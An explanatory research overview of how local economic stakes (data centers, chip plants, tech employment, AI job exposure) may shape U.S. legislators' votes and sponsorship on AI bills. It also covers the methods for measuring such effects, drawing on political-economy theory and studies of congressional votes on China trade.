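# Regional Economic Stakes and Legislators' Positions on AI Regulation

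## Why might the local economy shape a legislator's position on AI?

U.S. states introduced an estimated 86 bills on private companies' artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023 and 589 in 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) figures cited in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), a briefing from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Congress deals with AI mostly through laws on computer chips and attempts to stop states from regulating it.

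In any area of law, political scientists ask whether legislators follow the economies of the places that elect them. For AI, they ask whether having a data center, a chip plant, a large technology employer or a workforce that AI may displace affects how a legislator votes on AI bills, and which ones the legislator sponsors (introduces) or cosponsors (formally adds their name to after a colleague introduces them). A *local stake* is what a state or district stands to gain or lose economically from a bill, through jobs, investment, tax revenue or prices. Researchers have tested the influence of local stakes much more thoroughly on trade and energy than on AI, where the argument for that influence is still mainly theoretical.

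### What legislators take positions on

The term "AI bill" covers several different kinds of bill. Consumer-protection AI bills limit how companies and agencies may use AI on people, for example in hiring, lending or insurance. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes one such bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which the California legislature passed in 2026. It would forbid employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Both parties pass laws of this kind. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, states including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington enacted at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI.

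Frontier-model bills put safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025, and Illinois legislators passed one in 2026 that adds yearly audits by outside firms. Other bills promote AI. Texas and Utah have each set up a "regulatory sandbox", a program that temporarily lightens state rules while a company tests a product. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* traces several state efforts to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for states to copy.

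AI runs in data centers, which are warehouses of computers. For about fifteen years, Brennen writes, state legislation on them did little beyond granting tax breaks. That changed in 2026, in both Republican and Democratic states. Oklahoma enacted a ratepayer bill, meant to keep the cost of powering data centers off other customers' electricity bills. Idaho limited the water that data centers may buy for cooling, and Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment. Legislators in Maine and New York passed data center moratoriums, or temporary halts to permits or construction. Maine's governor vetoed the bill there, and New York's still awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision in July.

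The federal government decides some AI policy questions. Chip subsidies, chiefly those of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, pay companies to build semiconductor factories. Export controls limit sales abroad of advanced chips and chip-making tools. A federal ban on state AI laws would stop states from enforcing their own rules. The House put a ten-year ban into its 2025 budget bill, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

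The same local stake can lead a legislator to side with the AI industry on one bill and against it on another. If a state representative's district hosts a large data center, the property taxes it pays are a reason to vote against a moratorium, and the neighbors' electricity bills are a reason to vote for a ratepayer bill. Neither gives the representative much reason to care whether insurers let software review claims. A member of Congress with a chip plant at home might back subsidies for it and oppose export controls on its chips. So "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" are poor labels for anyone's position, and a local stake may predict votes on one kind of bill but not on another.

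### How many bills and laws there are

Trackers roughly agree that states considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but their counts of new laws differ by a factor of two. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports roughly 100 new laws in 38 states. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a fact-check for the Consumer Federation of America, reports 219. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, reports 144.

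| Count | What it took in | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winters and Weiland, from a Vanderbilt University database | Everything in state records that concerns AI, to August 2025 | 1,065 | 219 |
| Brennen, for New York University | AI laws, all of 2025; a further 37 data center laws counted apart | not given | 159 |
| MultiState | "AI-related" bills, all of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa; the Cato Institute gives the same totals | Measures that 38 states "adopted or enacted" in 2025 sessions | over 1,000 | about 100 |
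| A privacy association's tracker, in Winters and Weiland | Only bills that bind private organizations and apply across industries, to July 2025 | 56 | 6 |

Differing definitions can explain the gap, but timing cannot, since the largest number of laws comes from a snapshot taken in August. Winters and Weiland point out that the Vanderbilt database "includes everything", so a bill that sets up a task force or spends some money on AI counts the same as one that binds AI companies. Keyword searches of bill texts also pick up many irrelevant bills. The University of Denver's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker* checked its search terms against about 650 hand-sorted bills, then dropped 36 terms as too generic, including "bias" and "temperature".

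MultiState's breakdown of its 144 laws is the most useful for judging local stakes. Of these, 27 impose no duties on anyone, 22 bind only government agencies, and 67 deal with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings generated by AI. Only 28, about a fifth, put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI. Local employers gain or lose little from a study commission or a criminal penalty for sexual deepfakes. An analysis that pools all AI votes therefore consists mostly of votes in which the local economy has little at stake.

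### Four local stakes

Data centers bring a host county property tax revenue, a burst of construction work and a smaller permanent staff, but their costs spread over a wider area. A utility may need new lines and power plants to serve a data center, and unless regulators prevent it, all of the utility's customers help pay for them. To address a further risk, Oklahoma law requires the rates for large users to cover costs that would go unrecovered if a data center left or sharply cut its consumption. Voters can see the data center and their electricity bill, but the bill doesn't show how much of any increase the data center caused.

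A chip plant concentrates its benefits in one metropolitan area, which gets the factory jobs and the suppliers. The plant is also highly visible, and politicians attend its groundbreaking ceremony. Federal taxpayers across the country share the cost of the subsidy, and hardly any of them will notice it. Export controls, by contrast, benefit the whole country through national security, while the lost sales fall on particular firms and the towns around them.

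Technology jobs, meaning work at companies that design, build and sell AI and other software, cluster in a few metropolitan areas. A frontier-model bill imposes costs on these employers and spreads its benefits across everyone a dangerous model might harm. Ordinary voters do not see the compliance costs, but legislators hear about them from the companies and their associations. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, describes the argument of one such association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that differing state rules raise costs and create legal uncertainty, so the country needs a single national approach. The association adds that its members employ more than 1.6 million people. Those employees may disagree with their employers, and a district with many software engineers may also have many voters who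 want tighter rules for AI developers.

The fourth stake is the industries and workers that AI threatens. The usual measure is *AI exposure*, the share of an area's work that consists of tasks AI can do or assist with. Exposure does not predict job losses, because a worker whose tasks AI assists may become more productive and better paid. Any job losses would fall on the displaced workers and the places where they live, while employers and customers would gain from cheaper services. Voters will find it hard to tell whether AI caused the losses, because a layoff has many possible explanations and people don't see the jobs that companies never advertise.

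### Why organized groups tend to get their way

In his classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they live under and that it works mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that voters all decide at once, infrequently, and on all issues together. Learning about any single policy takes effort and one vote will hardly change it, so most people sensibly stay ignorant of most of what a legislature does. When a policy gives a lot to a small group at a small loss to everyone else, the small group has reason to learn about it, organize and press for it, while the others lose too little to make finding out worth the trouble.

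Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. He thought an informed public would have voted it down. A representative who denied ten large industries their favors would face ten determined enemies at the next election, and the people who paid for those favors would not form a coalition to defend him. In return, industries must supply what a party needs, which Stigler reduced to votes and resources, including campaign money. Small groups find this easier than large ones because each member's contribution matters and shirkers stand out. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, as ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, explains.

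Stigler also tested whether local economies shape state law, using the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, but railroads did not, because they were losing short-haul freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks and where railroads had less to fear because their average haul was long. States with better highways also set higher limits. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation among states in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent evidence that a state's economy can predict its regulations, but it doesn't show how individual legislators voted.

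His test on occupational licensing gave weaker results. He expected states with larger and more urban occupations to license them sooner, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust". States with many livestock licensed veterinarians later. Livestock farmers, who are veterinarians' customers, are easy to identify and can organize, and opponents with a concentrated stake like theirs can delay regulation that an organized occupation wants.

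Stigler also thought the smallest industries lacked the resources to influence politics unless they had some special advantage, such as being concentrated in a thinly settled area. A chip plant or a row of data centers in a rural district has that advantage. He also argued that workers in a national job market gain little from protection in one state, because employers recruit elsewhere. By that logic, a state legislator can do more for nurses and therapists, who mostly treat patients nearby, than for programmers. Several recent measures fit this argument. Oregon has reserved titles such as "registered nurse" for humans, and California's legislature passed a bill in 2026 against offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots.

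The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policy changes by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or dispersed (Gustavsson 1980, *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*). He used the term client politics for cases where benefits are concentrated and costs are dispersed. Course slides from Stanford's business school give river and harbor projects as the example (Stanford GSB 2001), and chip subsidies and data center tax breaks also fit this type. The reverse case is entrepreneurial politics, so called because somebody has to take up the cause of a public that will not organize itself. Frontier-model bills and ratepayer bills seem to fit this type. When costs and benefits are both concentrated, organized groups fight each other, as when a health profession confronts the makers of a medical AI tool. Consumer-protection AI bills are harder to place. A bill on hiring software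 affects employers in every district, so it should probably be a weak test of local stakes.

Sam Peltzman revised Stigler's theory in 1976 with a model in which a politician sets a regulated price *p* to maximize support *M*(*p*, *π*), which falls as the price rises and grows with the industry's profit *π*. At the price that gives the industry its greatest profit, a small cut costs the industry almost nothing and pleases every customer, so the politician always sets the price below that level. Something similar may hold for AI: a legislator from a district that depends on technology firms can still vote for rules that please many people and cost those firms little. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's frontier-model bill in 2024, then signed a narrower one by Wiener in 2025.

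Companies in the same industry can also disagree about regulation. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, summarizes Peltzman's later point that even worthwhile safety rules can favor big companies, because an established drug maker absorbs the cost of drug approval more easily than a small innovator. Similarly, a leading AI developer might tolerate a frontier-model law that would heavily burden a startup. A legislator who wants to help the local AI industry would then need to know which kinds of AI companies operate locally.

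### Reelection, and whom legislators hear

Stigler's account needs a reason for legislators to care, and the standard one is reelection. In *Congress* (1974), David Mayhew divided what members do to stay in office into advertising (making their names known), credit claiming and position taking. Credit claiming means getting people to believe that the member personally brought about something good. It works best for benefits small and local enough that one member could plausibly have delivered them, and Mayhew thought construction projects especially useful. He observed that a congressman may get credit for a dam he had nothing to do with building, but nobody will believe he curbed inflation.

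He cites Frank Thompson, a New Jersey Democrat who gained three unfamiliar counties in a 1966 redistricting and lost them by 4,600 votes. Thompson spent the next few years on local chores, such as handling dairy farmers' business with the Department of Agriculture, and by 1970 he carried the part of his district outside his home county by 6,000 votes. Legislators could easily claim this kind of credit for a chip plant or a data center.

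Position taking requires a public statement but no results. Often it takes the form of a roll-call vote, which records each legislator's choice by name. Mayhew wrote that most roll calls cause little stir at home, but that some national interest groups watch how every member votes on a single issue and try to reward or punish them for it. Sponsorship may reach an even narrower audience. One House member said he stopped stressing his sponsorship of a certain bill because voters at home noticed only that the act might help people. If that is typical, sponsoring an AI bill is mostly a signal to groups that follow the subject closely.

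Legislators hear from some constituents much more than others. Miller and Stokes, in *Constituency Influence in Congress* (1963), concluded that most people know too little to hold their representatives to account. According to Stephen Ansolabehere of Harvard, this led to a view of Congress in which interest groups, ideologues and wealthy donors have the influence that ordinary voters lack. Citizens can gain influence by doing more than voting, at least on issues that everyone has heard of. *Representation in an Era of Political and Economic Inequality* (2017) compares people's opinions in a 2012 survey with their representatives' roll-call votes. It finds that political engagement beyond voting was associated with closer agreement chiefly on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Few AI bills have been nearly as prominent. On most of them, a company planning a large investment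 will get a legislator's attention more easily than the people living near the site.

### Why a legislator might ignore the local economy

In the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Asya Magazinnik says that legislators want good policy, professional advancement and a majority for their party, as well as reelection. A legislator who believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or that regulation will give China the lead in AI, may vote on that belief regardless of what the district produces.

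Party can work the same way, though on AI its influence depends on the bill. Brennen found that by July 2026, 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had enacted some AI law that year. The parties differ more in the content of their laws. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa describe Democratic coastal states as drawn to broad rules on transparency and risk reporting, and conservative states as drawn to rules on specific harms such as child exploitation and election interference. California and New York, the first states with frontier-model laws, are both Democratic and have many technology jobs. If local economic stakes were decisive, those jobs should have made the laws harder to pass there. Donors also complicate the link between a district's economy and its legislator's position, because their money often comes from outside the district. Mayhew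 suspected that some benefits go back to the places the money came from.

Another reason is that voters may never connect a local project with a policy. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that voters reward or punish a legislator only if they can trace effects back to the legislator's vote, a condition he called *traceability*. The idea is prominent but has had few direct tests, according to *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, which examines it with two survey experiments. In *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, Brian Hamel compared two New Deal jobs programs. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid workers itself, while the Public Works Administration subsidized employment at private firms. The direct program raised the vote for the Democrats, who had enacted both, and the subsidized one had no discernible effect.

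That result complicates the simple argument about local stakes, because chip plants and data centers resemble the subsidized program. The government supplies money or a tax break, and a private company does the hiring. If voters thank the company, the legislator gains little by voting for the subsidy. But Hamel's evidence comes from the 1930s and concerns how voters behaved. Legislators may still vote for a chip plant because they think it wins votes, even if they are wrong. Mayhew admitted that the effect of local benefits at the polls was "extraordinarily difficult" to measure, but he doubted that any congressman felt able to wait for the answer.

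### Four predictions

These arguments lead to a testable prediction for each of the four stakes. Each prediction compares legislators of the same party, because party and local industry overlap heavily.

If local economic stakes shape votes, legislators whose districts collect property taxes from data centers would oppose moratoriums on them more often than other legislators in the state. Support for bills to protect ratepayers would be strongest in districts that share the data centers' utility but not the tax revenue. If the two groups vote alike, something other than the local stake explains their votes.

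Members of Congress with a chip plant built or promised in their district are likely to vote for chip subsidies more often than those without one, and to oppose export controls on the plant's products. Members whose local firms only design chips are also likely to oppose export controls, but to be less enthusiastic about factory subsidies.

If the local economy shapes legislators' positions, those from areas where AI developers and other software firms employ many people would be more likely to vote against bills regulating frontier models and for a federal ban on state AI laws. They would probably vote like the rest of their party on criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes, which cost those employers little.

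Workers' exposure to AI should by itself predict little about whether their legislator sponsors bills to protect them. Among equally exposed districts, sponsors should come more often from those where the exposed workers have licenses or unions than from those full of exposed office workers with neither. New York's 2025 law on state agencies' use of AI, which forbids AI systems to displace state employees or override their union contracts, is the kind of measure to expect. If both kinds of district produce sponsors equally often, legislators are responding to voters' own worries about AI, and organized groups matter less here than Stigler would have thought.

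## How can the effect of local stakes on votes be measured?

Testing predictions like these requires a numerical measure of each district's stake in a bill and a way to separate the effect of that stake from other influences on a legislator's vote, above all party.

### Putting a number on the stake

The usual measure starts from where people in a district work. For each industry, researchers multiply its share of local jobs by the effect the bill would have on it, then add up the results:

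*E* = sum over industries of (local jobs in the industry ÷ all local jobs) × (effect of the bill on the industry)

Suppose a frontier-model bill would hurt software companies badly, for a score of −2, and slightly help the law and audit firms that sell compliance work, for a score of +1. Every other industry scores zero. In a district with 10% of its jobs in software and 4% in law and auditing, *E* is 0.10 × (−2) + 0.04 × 1 = −0.16. In a district with 1% in software and 4% in law and auditing, *E* is +0.02, so the bill would bring a small gain.

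Bombardini, Li and Trebbi (2023), in *Did US Politicians Expect the China Shock?*, built this measure for House votes on trade with China. They measured the effect on each industry as the five-year growth in China's sales of that industry's goods to eight other rich countries, relative to the size of the American market for those goods. They used sales to other countries because American imports also depend on conditions inside the United States. The job shares came from County Business Patterns, the Census Bureau's yearly count of jobs by county and industry. They calculated a stake for each commuting zone, a group of counties that share a labor market, and averaged these, weighted by population, to get a figure for each House district.

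Local stakes are harder to measure for AI bills than for trade bills. Trade statistics record how fast imports of each good grew, but no statistics record what a frontier-model law costs a software company. A researcher has to estimate that cost or use job shares alone, which means assuming every software job has the same stake. State legislative districts also often cover only part of a county, so researchers can't use county job counts to distinguish districts within the same county.

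The formula works especially poorly for data centers because it counts only jobs. A better measure is their capacity in megawatts relative to the local tax base or the utility's sales.

### The data for each stake

*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) uses a commercial dataset of 5,105 data center campuses that are operating, under construction or planned. The dataset gives the power capacity of only about half of them, and some of those figures are the vendor's estimates from floor area. The researchers filled in the rest with averages, mostly for the same state and year. These averages are reasonable for national totals, but they hide differences between districts in the same state, which a study of votes depends on.

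Planned sites are also hard to count, because many will probably never open. If every data center in the dataset with an opening date up to 2030 were running, the country's data centers would use 2,086 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than three times the consulting firm McKinsey's forecast for 2030. But legislators consider promised projects too when they vote, so dropping the unbuilt ones may be as misleading as counting them all. The *IM3 Open Source Data Center Atlas*, from the federal laboratory PNNL, is an open alternative. It takes the county and floor area of existing facilities from a crowd-sourced map, but floor area is only a rough guide to power use.

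The Commerce Department has announced its CHIPS Act awards by company, amount and site, so researchers can match awards for chip plants to districts. But an award measures promised federal money, and the jobs may come years later or not at all. County Business Patterns is the natural source for technology employment, but its industry codes group AI developers with other software companies. The codes also change over time, and Bombardini and her coauthors mostly avoided data from before 1988 because a revision had created an artificial break in the data.

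An area's AI exposure score is the average of its occupations' exposure ratings, weighted by how common each occupation is there. Scores are usually highest in white-collar cities. The calculation is the stake formula with occupations in place of industries, except that the score has no plus or minus sign, because exposure can help or hurt workers.

### The voting model

Most statistical studies of roll-call votes use some version of this equation:

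Probability of a yes vote = Φ(*β* × *E* + *γ* × party + *θ* × ideology score + state effect + bill effect)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, +1 gives 84% and −1 gives 16%. Researchers find the values of *β*, *γ* and *θ* that best fit the recorded votes.

The weight on the local stake is *β*. If *β* is zero, two legislators who are otherwise alike are equally likely to vote yes, whatever their districts stand to gain. Party is 1 for a Republican and 0 for a Democrat. The ideology score places a legislator on a liberal-to-conservative scale, so it separates moderates from hard-liners in the same party. The best-known scores for Congress are DW-Nominate, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed from members' roll-call votes.

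The state effect is a constant for each state that accounts for whatever its legislators have in common, such as electricity prices or a powerful governor. The bill effect is a constant for each bill, which accounts for some bills being popular everywhere. With both in the equation, *β* depends on comparing legislators from the same state who voted on the same bill.

The weights on party and ideology need to differ between bills, because the parties do not always take the same sides. In one set of estimates by Bombardini and colleagues, the weight on ideology was 1.02 for the China votes of 1990–1992, about zero for those of 1993–1996 and 0.65 for those of 1997–2001. The weight probably varies at least as much across AI bills. If a study pools a deepfake bill with a transparency bill and gives ideology a single weight, some of the partisan difference that the weight misses will show up as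 an effect of local industry.

Legislators also vote on what they expect, which may differ from what later happens. Suppose two districts have equally large manufacturing sectors, but one will suffer far more from imports. If their representatives know only the size of the sector, they will vote alike, and a researcher who assumes that they foresaw the difference will wrongly conclude that they didn't care about it. For the votes of 1997–2001, the estimate of *β* was −0.02 when the researchers assumed perfect foresight, and about −0.8 when they assumed that members forecast from little more than the district's current share of manufacturing jobs. The right stake to measure for an AI vote is therefore the one that legislators could have known about when they voted.

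A simulation can't replace this kind of estimate. *PoliticalSim* (2026), in which AI agents play the legislators, uses the same stake formula, but its designers fixed the weights in advance and describe them as assumptions. For members elected by districts, the weights are 0.7 on the constituency and 0.3 on the party. If the simulated members follow their districts, that is therefore no evidence that real legislators do.

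### How party can create a false effect

Suppose a chamber of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans votes on a bill to regulate data centers. Thirty of the Republicans and 10 of the Democrats have a data center in their district. Whether or not their district has one, 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support the bill.

| | Host districts | Other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 9 of 10 vote yes | 36 of 40 vote yes |
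| Republicans | 12 of 30 vote yes | 8 of 20 vote yes |
| All members | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 44 of 60 (73.3%) |

Data centers have no effect on anyone's vote, but support is about 21 points lower in host districts because three quarters of them elected Republicans, compared with one third of other districts. Within each party, support is the same in host districts as elsewhere.

A skew like this is plausible because the data centers planned for 2026–2030 are in census tracts about a fifth as densely populated as tracts without any, according to Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, and thinly populated places tend to elect Republicans.

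However, comparing members within each party leaves few on each side. With only ten Democratic hosts, one changed vote moves their support by ten percentage points. On a single vote in this chamber, a true effect would have to be about 17 points for a researcher to confidently distinguish it from chance. A study of one roll call in one chamber can therefore easily miss a real but moderate effect.

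Similar false gaps occur in real data. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) compares two groups of projects: those in counties that restricted data centers within six months of the project's announcement, and all others. Construction had started on 16% of the first group and 47% of the second. Among projects of similar size announced in the same month, the gap shrank from 31 points to 8, and the margin of error included zero. Most projects in the first group dated from 2026 and had had little time to break ground.

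### When companies choose friendly places

Controlling for party does not help if companies choose districts for their politics. Data center developers look for officials who offer quick permits and tax breaks. Officials may also prepare long in advance. Miklian points to Prineville, Oregon, where city leaders set aside land for development decades before Facebook built there. If legislators from such places vote with the industry, the area's friendliness to business may have attracted the data center rather than resulted from it.

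Researchers can compare how legislators' votes change after a company announces a site in their district with how votes change among same-party colleagues whose districts got no project. This removes the influence of anything constant about a legislator, such as long-standing friendliness to business. The comparison assumes that both groups' votes would otherwise have changed in the same way.

Miklian applied this design to county governments, following 274 counties with a first announced project and 2,507 with none, month by month from 2017 to October 2026. First restrictions on data centers were rare, at about one per 1,000 monthly observations. The monthly chance of adopting one was 1.76 percentage points higher in the six months starting with an announcement, and the increase was much smaller after that. This is good evidence that announcements provoke restrictions, but it covers county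 and city officials, not state legislators.

A project's announcement date is an imprecise marker of when local reactions begin. Companies often negotiate in private for months, and nine counties adopted a restriction before the month in which a project was announced. Places without a project react too. Of the 445 counties with restrictions, 256 had no recorded project. If legislators elsewhere respond to the same news, comparing them with legislators from host districts will understate the effect.

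The method is also hard to apply to legislators because it needs similar votes before and after a change in local stakes. The House voted on China's trade status every year from 1990 to 2001, and about one member in six changed sides in a typical year. AI bills are too new and too varied to provide a comparable series of votes.

When there are no before-and-after votes to compare, researchers can look for an *instrument*, something that affects where data centers go but has no other connection to the outcome. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) uses one because developers may prefer states where they expect cheap power. The instrument is the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow the interstates, and planners in 1947 could not have been responding to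 today's electricity prices.

A simple comparison within regions found almost no link between data centers and household electricity prices. An estimate using highway length as an instrument for data center capacity found that doubling a state's capacity lowered prices by 3.5%, although highway length predicted data centers only weakly. Highway length would be a poor instrument for studying votes because highways also shaped the suburbs, which have their own politics, and because a statewide figure is the same for every legislator in a state.

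### Shift-share instruments

A *shift-share instrument* is a version of the stake formula designed to remove this kind of bias. The *shares* are the fractions of a district's jobs in each industry, usually measured before the change under study. The *shifts* are changes to each industry that come from outside the district, such as growth in Chinese exports to other rich countries. Multiplying each share by its industry's shift and adding the results predicts how hard the change should hit the district, without using data on what happened there afterward.

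Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, explain when the result is trustworthy. If the government sets each industry's subsidy by lottery, a district's average subsidy, weighted by its jobs in each industry, is also random, even though its mix of industries is not. This argument needs many industries, because with only a few, the high subsidies might happen to go to industries in unusual places. Each district's job shares must also add up to one, or the researcher must adjust for the shortfall.

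If the shifts are not random, a researcher can rely on the shares instead. This requires assuming that districts with many jobs in an industry and those with few would have changed in parallel if nothing had happened to the industry. This is a strong assumption because other events may affect the same districts.

Neither argument transfers easily to AI. A frontier-model bill affects only a handful of industries, too few for chance differences among them to average out. Districts with many software jobs also have more graduates and younger voters, so their legislators' votes on technology would probably have changed differently anyway. The method looks more promising for AI exposure, which covers hundreds of occupations. But AI has advanced most in desk work, so a study would still need to compare districts with similar levels of education.

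Political scientists have often used the method carelessly. Park (2026), in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, found 35 journal articles that used it, but only a few discussed and tested their assumptions. When he reworked a study of Chinese imports and European elections with corrected procedures, its findings were no longer statistically significant. Part of the problem is that districts with similar industries share unmeasured influences even when they are far apart. The same influences may affect software districts in Washington and Texas, for example, and a study that treats those districts as independent will understate the uncertainty of its estimates.

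### Ideology scores can hide local stakes

Suppose a district's refineries lead its representative to vote against environmental rules for ten years. Those votes make the representative's ideology score more conservative. A study of the next energy bill that controls for this score will attribute some of the refineries' influence to ideology and underestimate *β*.

Bombardini and her coauthors acknowledge this limit. In their model, the weight on ideology reflects the concerns of members and local voters across all the main issues, and *β* measures only the additional response to Chinese imports. Leaving out the ideology score creates the opposite problem, since some members vote on principle, and their districts may have elected them for it.

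A sensible study reports results both with and without the score. It can also use a score from before the data center or chip plant arrived, or one based only on votes about unrelated subjects. If adding the score barely changes *β*, the problem is small. If *β* shrinks a lot, the roll calls alone can't be used to determine how much is due to the local economy.

### Votes that reveal little

When nearly everyone votes the same way, there is almost no difference to explain. The House voted 417–3 on data centers. If 200 of the 420 members voting came from host districts, and all three opponents were among them, support would be 98.5% in host districts and 100% elsewhere. Poole and Rosenthal leave out roll calls in which less than 2.5% of members are on the losing side, which would exclude both this vote and the Senate's 99–1 vote against the federal ban on state AI laws.

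Local stakes can matter even when a vote is lopsided. Sponsors often change a bill until the industries that could block it are satisfied, so by the time of the vote nobody has much to lose. The local economy has then influenced the bill's text, but its effect does not appear in the roll call.

Large packages cause a different problem because legislators cast one vote on many issues. The 2025 budget bill covered taxes, health spending and the ban on state AI laws, so House members' votes on it are weak evidence of what they thought of the ban. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, left about 89 budget bills out of its collection for a similar reason.

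Other actions can reveal positions that these votes do not. An amendment to remove one provision from a package gives legislators a direct vote on that provision. Committee votes take place before leaders have settled every dispute, though legislators often seek seats on the committees that handle their districts' industries. Letters to party leaders or agencies show who cared enough to sign, but those who did not sign may have disagreed or never seen the letter.

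Cosponsorship is probably the most useful measure of legislators' positions, because it leaves a record even for bills that never reach a vote. However, it requires little of them, and they may do it as a favor to a colleague. The data are easy to get. The files behind the University of Denver tracker include each bill's sponsors, committees and history, although they have no standard field for how far a bill advanced.

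### Fifty states and copied bills

States with many technology jobs tend to be richer, more urban and more Democratic, so the effect of those jobs is hard to isolate. A study that uses statewide economic figures has at most fifty different values of the stake, even if it includes thousands of legislators. Treating each legislator as an independent observation makes the result look far more certain than it is. Measuring stakes by district and including a constant for each state solves much of this problem, because the study then compares legislators within the same state.

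Copying further reduces the number of independent cases, because legislators borrow bills from other states and from lobbying groups. Pham and colleagues measured some of this copying in 1,804 state and federal AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They compared the bills with three model texts, one reportedly from the human resources software company Workday, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council. They scored the similarity of individual sentences by how much editing it would take to turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a model text if at least ten of the model's sentences matched sentences in the bill with a score of 80% or more.

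By that test, 12 bills resembled the Lawyers' Committee text, nine resembled Workday's and four resembled the Exchange Council's. That is little more than 1% of the collection, but the researchers searched for only three models and did not count bills that copied one another. The count also depends on the cutoff, which a Connecticut bill that journalists had linked to the Workday text missed.

Bills resembling the Workday text appeared in Illinois, California, New York, Washington, Oklahoma and Rhode Island. Treating them as separate responses to six state economies would count one company's draft several times. A better method is to group bills that share text and treat each group as a single case when calculating the margin of error. Sponsorship of a copied bill can still be informative, because somebody in each state chose to introduce it. Researchers can test whether the sponsors' districts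 differ from those of same-party colleagues who did not sponsor the bill.

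## What do votes on trade show about local stakes?

Trade with China is the best-tested case of local stakes in Congress because it avoids most of the measurement problems that AI bills raise. The House voted on nearly the same question every year for twelve years. Chinese imports hurt particular industries, and so the towns where those industries employed people. The imports grew mainly because of economic reforms in China, which had nothing to do with how any American district voted.

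A local stake can affect roll-call votes in two ways. Sitting members may change how they vote, or voters may elect different members. Studies of trade have found evidence of both. Sitting members changed their votes on trade and a few related subjects, while a new member can change how a district is represented in votes on every subject.

### Sitting members changed their votes on trade

Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, followed House votes from 1990 to 2010. They measured the local stake as the growth in Chinese imports, weighted by each industry's share of local jobs, a method they took from the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson. Booms in American demand raise imports but also help local factories, which can hide the damage imports do. Feigenbaum and Hall addressed this problem with a shift-share instrument based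 on China's sales to other rich countries.

Members whose districts suffered larger import shocks voted in a more protectionist direction on trade bills. On all other bills, their voting did not change. This makes the trade result more convincing, because if hard-hit districts had simply been turning more liberal or more conservative, their members' votes would have moved on taxes and abortion as well. The shift was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts and about twice as large in competitive ones, according to Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*

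Feigenbaum and Hall also found that import shocks had no effect on incumbents' reelection rates, their chances of facing a primary challenger or which party held the seat. They think incumbents protected themselves by changing their positions on trade. Voters may instead have paid no attention to trade votes, in which case members worried unnecessarily. Roll calls can't show which explanation is right, but the larger shift in competitive districts suggests that members believed their trade votes mattered.

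The change extended to some issues related to trade. *From Tiananmen to outsourcing*, a study of congressional votes on China, reports that after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, legislators from districts hit hard by import competition took more hostile positions toward the country. Autor and colleagues cite similar findings for foreign-policy bills that rebuke China. A member whose district is losing jobs to imports may therefore use a wider set of bills to respond.

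### What members knew when they voted on China

Normal trade status let Chinese goods enter the United States at ordinary tariff rates. The president renewed it every year, and Congress could object. After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, many members objected, mostly over human rights. The House voted to end the status in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but each time the Senate or a presidential veto kept it in place. From 1993 on, the House voted every year to keep the status, and in 2000 it voted to make it permanent.

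Bombardini and colleagues used these votes to study how much members cared about local import competition and how much of it they expected. A simple voting model can't separate the two.

The method separates import growth into a predictable part and a surprising part. Anyone could have roughly forecast a district's import growth from its share of manufacturing jobs and its recent import growth. If members' votes followed that forecast but were unrelated to import growth beyond it, then members cared about imports but didn't see the rest coming. If their votes also followed the surprising part, they must have known more than the forecast contained.

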